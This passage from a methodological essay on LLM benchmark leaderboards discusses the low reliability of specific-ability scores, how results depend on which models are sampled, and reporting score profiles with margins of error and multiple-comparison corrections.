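Here reliability is the squared correlation between the factor and its best estimate from the answers. With the median reliabilities that Hardy and colleagues report, the lowest possible correlation between two equally valid sets of scores is 0.70 for general ability. The specific abilities of MMLU-Pro, BBH, GPQA and MuSR have reliabilities of 0.25 to 0.29, so their lowest possible correlations are between −0.50 and −0.42. Two equally valid sets of BBH-specific scores could therefore tend to rank the models in opposite orders.

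These reliabilities are low partly because each sample contained few items. With ten times as many similar items, a reliability of 0.25 would rise to about 0.77. Specific scores from small samples are therefore a poor basis for judging individual models, but the full benchmarks may still contain information about specific abilities.

The estimates also depend on which models researchers include. On most of these scales, zero is the average ability in the data, so adding many stronger models lowers an older model's estimate even though its answers have not changed. Kipnis and colleagues acknowledge that many of their models are closely related, and compare the extreme case to testing batches of clones. These similarities can distort the estimated properties of items and therefore the choice of which items to keep.

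Missing data restrict these methods further. Developers of the leading commercial models generally do not publish parameter counts, so nobody can include those models in a regression on size without guessing. Bifactor IRT requires answers to individual items, which leaderboards do not release consistently, as Jiang and colleagues point out. Kearns needed only average scores on subtasks, but he could not use them to check whether the questions within a subtask measure the same thing.

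### Reporting a profile with uncertainty

A simpler remedy is to report a profile of separate benchmark scores, each with a margin of error. A profile doesn't require the benchmarks to be commensurable, because it doesn't offset points on one against points on another. It requires unidimensionality only if someone reads a benchmark's score as the amount of one ability. Local independence still affects the margins of error, which should be wider when items overlap.

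If the items were independent, the 95% margins for a model with average scores on v2 would be about ±4.2 percentage points on IFEval, ±3.6 on MuSR, ±2.6 on GPQA, ±2.5 on MATH, ±1.3 on BBH and ±0.9 on MMLU-Pro. A three-point difference between two models could easily be due to chance on IFEval, but probably not on MMLU-Pro. Comparing the two models' answers item by item is usually more precise, because both answer the same easy and hard questions.

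A profile gives readers more opportunities to mistake chance for a real difference. If two models are equally good on six independent benchmarks and we test each difference at the 95% level, there is a 26% chance that at least one difference will seem real. Using 99.2% intervals reduces this to about 5%.

Some scores also add little to a profile. The psychometrician Shelby Haberman proposed in 2008 that a subscore is worth reporting only if it predicts a test taker's true result on that part of the test better than the total score does. BBH and MMLU-Pro rank the v2 models almost identically, so a leaderboard could combine them and lose little information. IFEval and MATH have the strongest case for separate scores because their specific factors are the most reliable.

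Unlike latent regression, a profile gives the same result to two models with identical answers, whatever their size. But it does not show whether a high IFEval score comes from general ability or from a particular skill at following instructions. A researcher studying the effects of a tuning method may need that distinction, and latent regression is better suited to making it, but someone choosing a model usually needs to know only how well it follows instructions.

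Hardy and colleagues recommend that leaderboards show confidence intervals or reliability coefficients next to their ranks. A leaderboard could also show the median score of models with similar size and tuning beside each score in the profile. Readers would then see whether a model does unusually well for its type, and its score would still depend only on its own answers.
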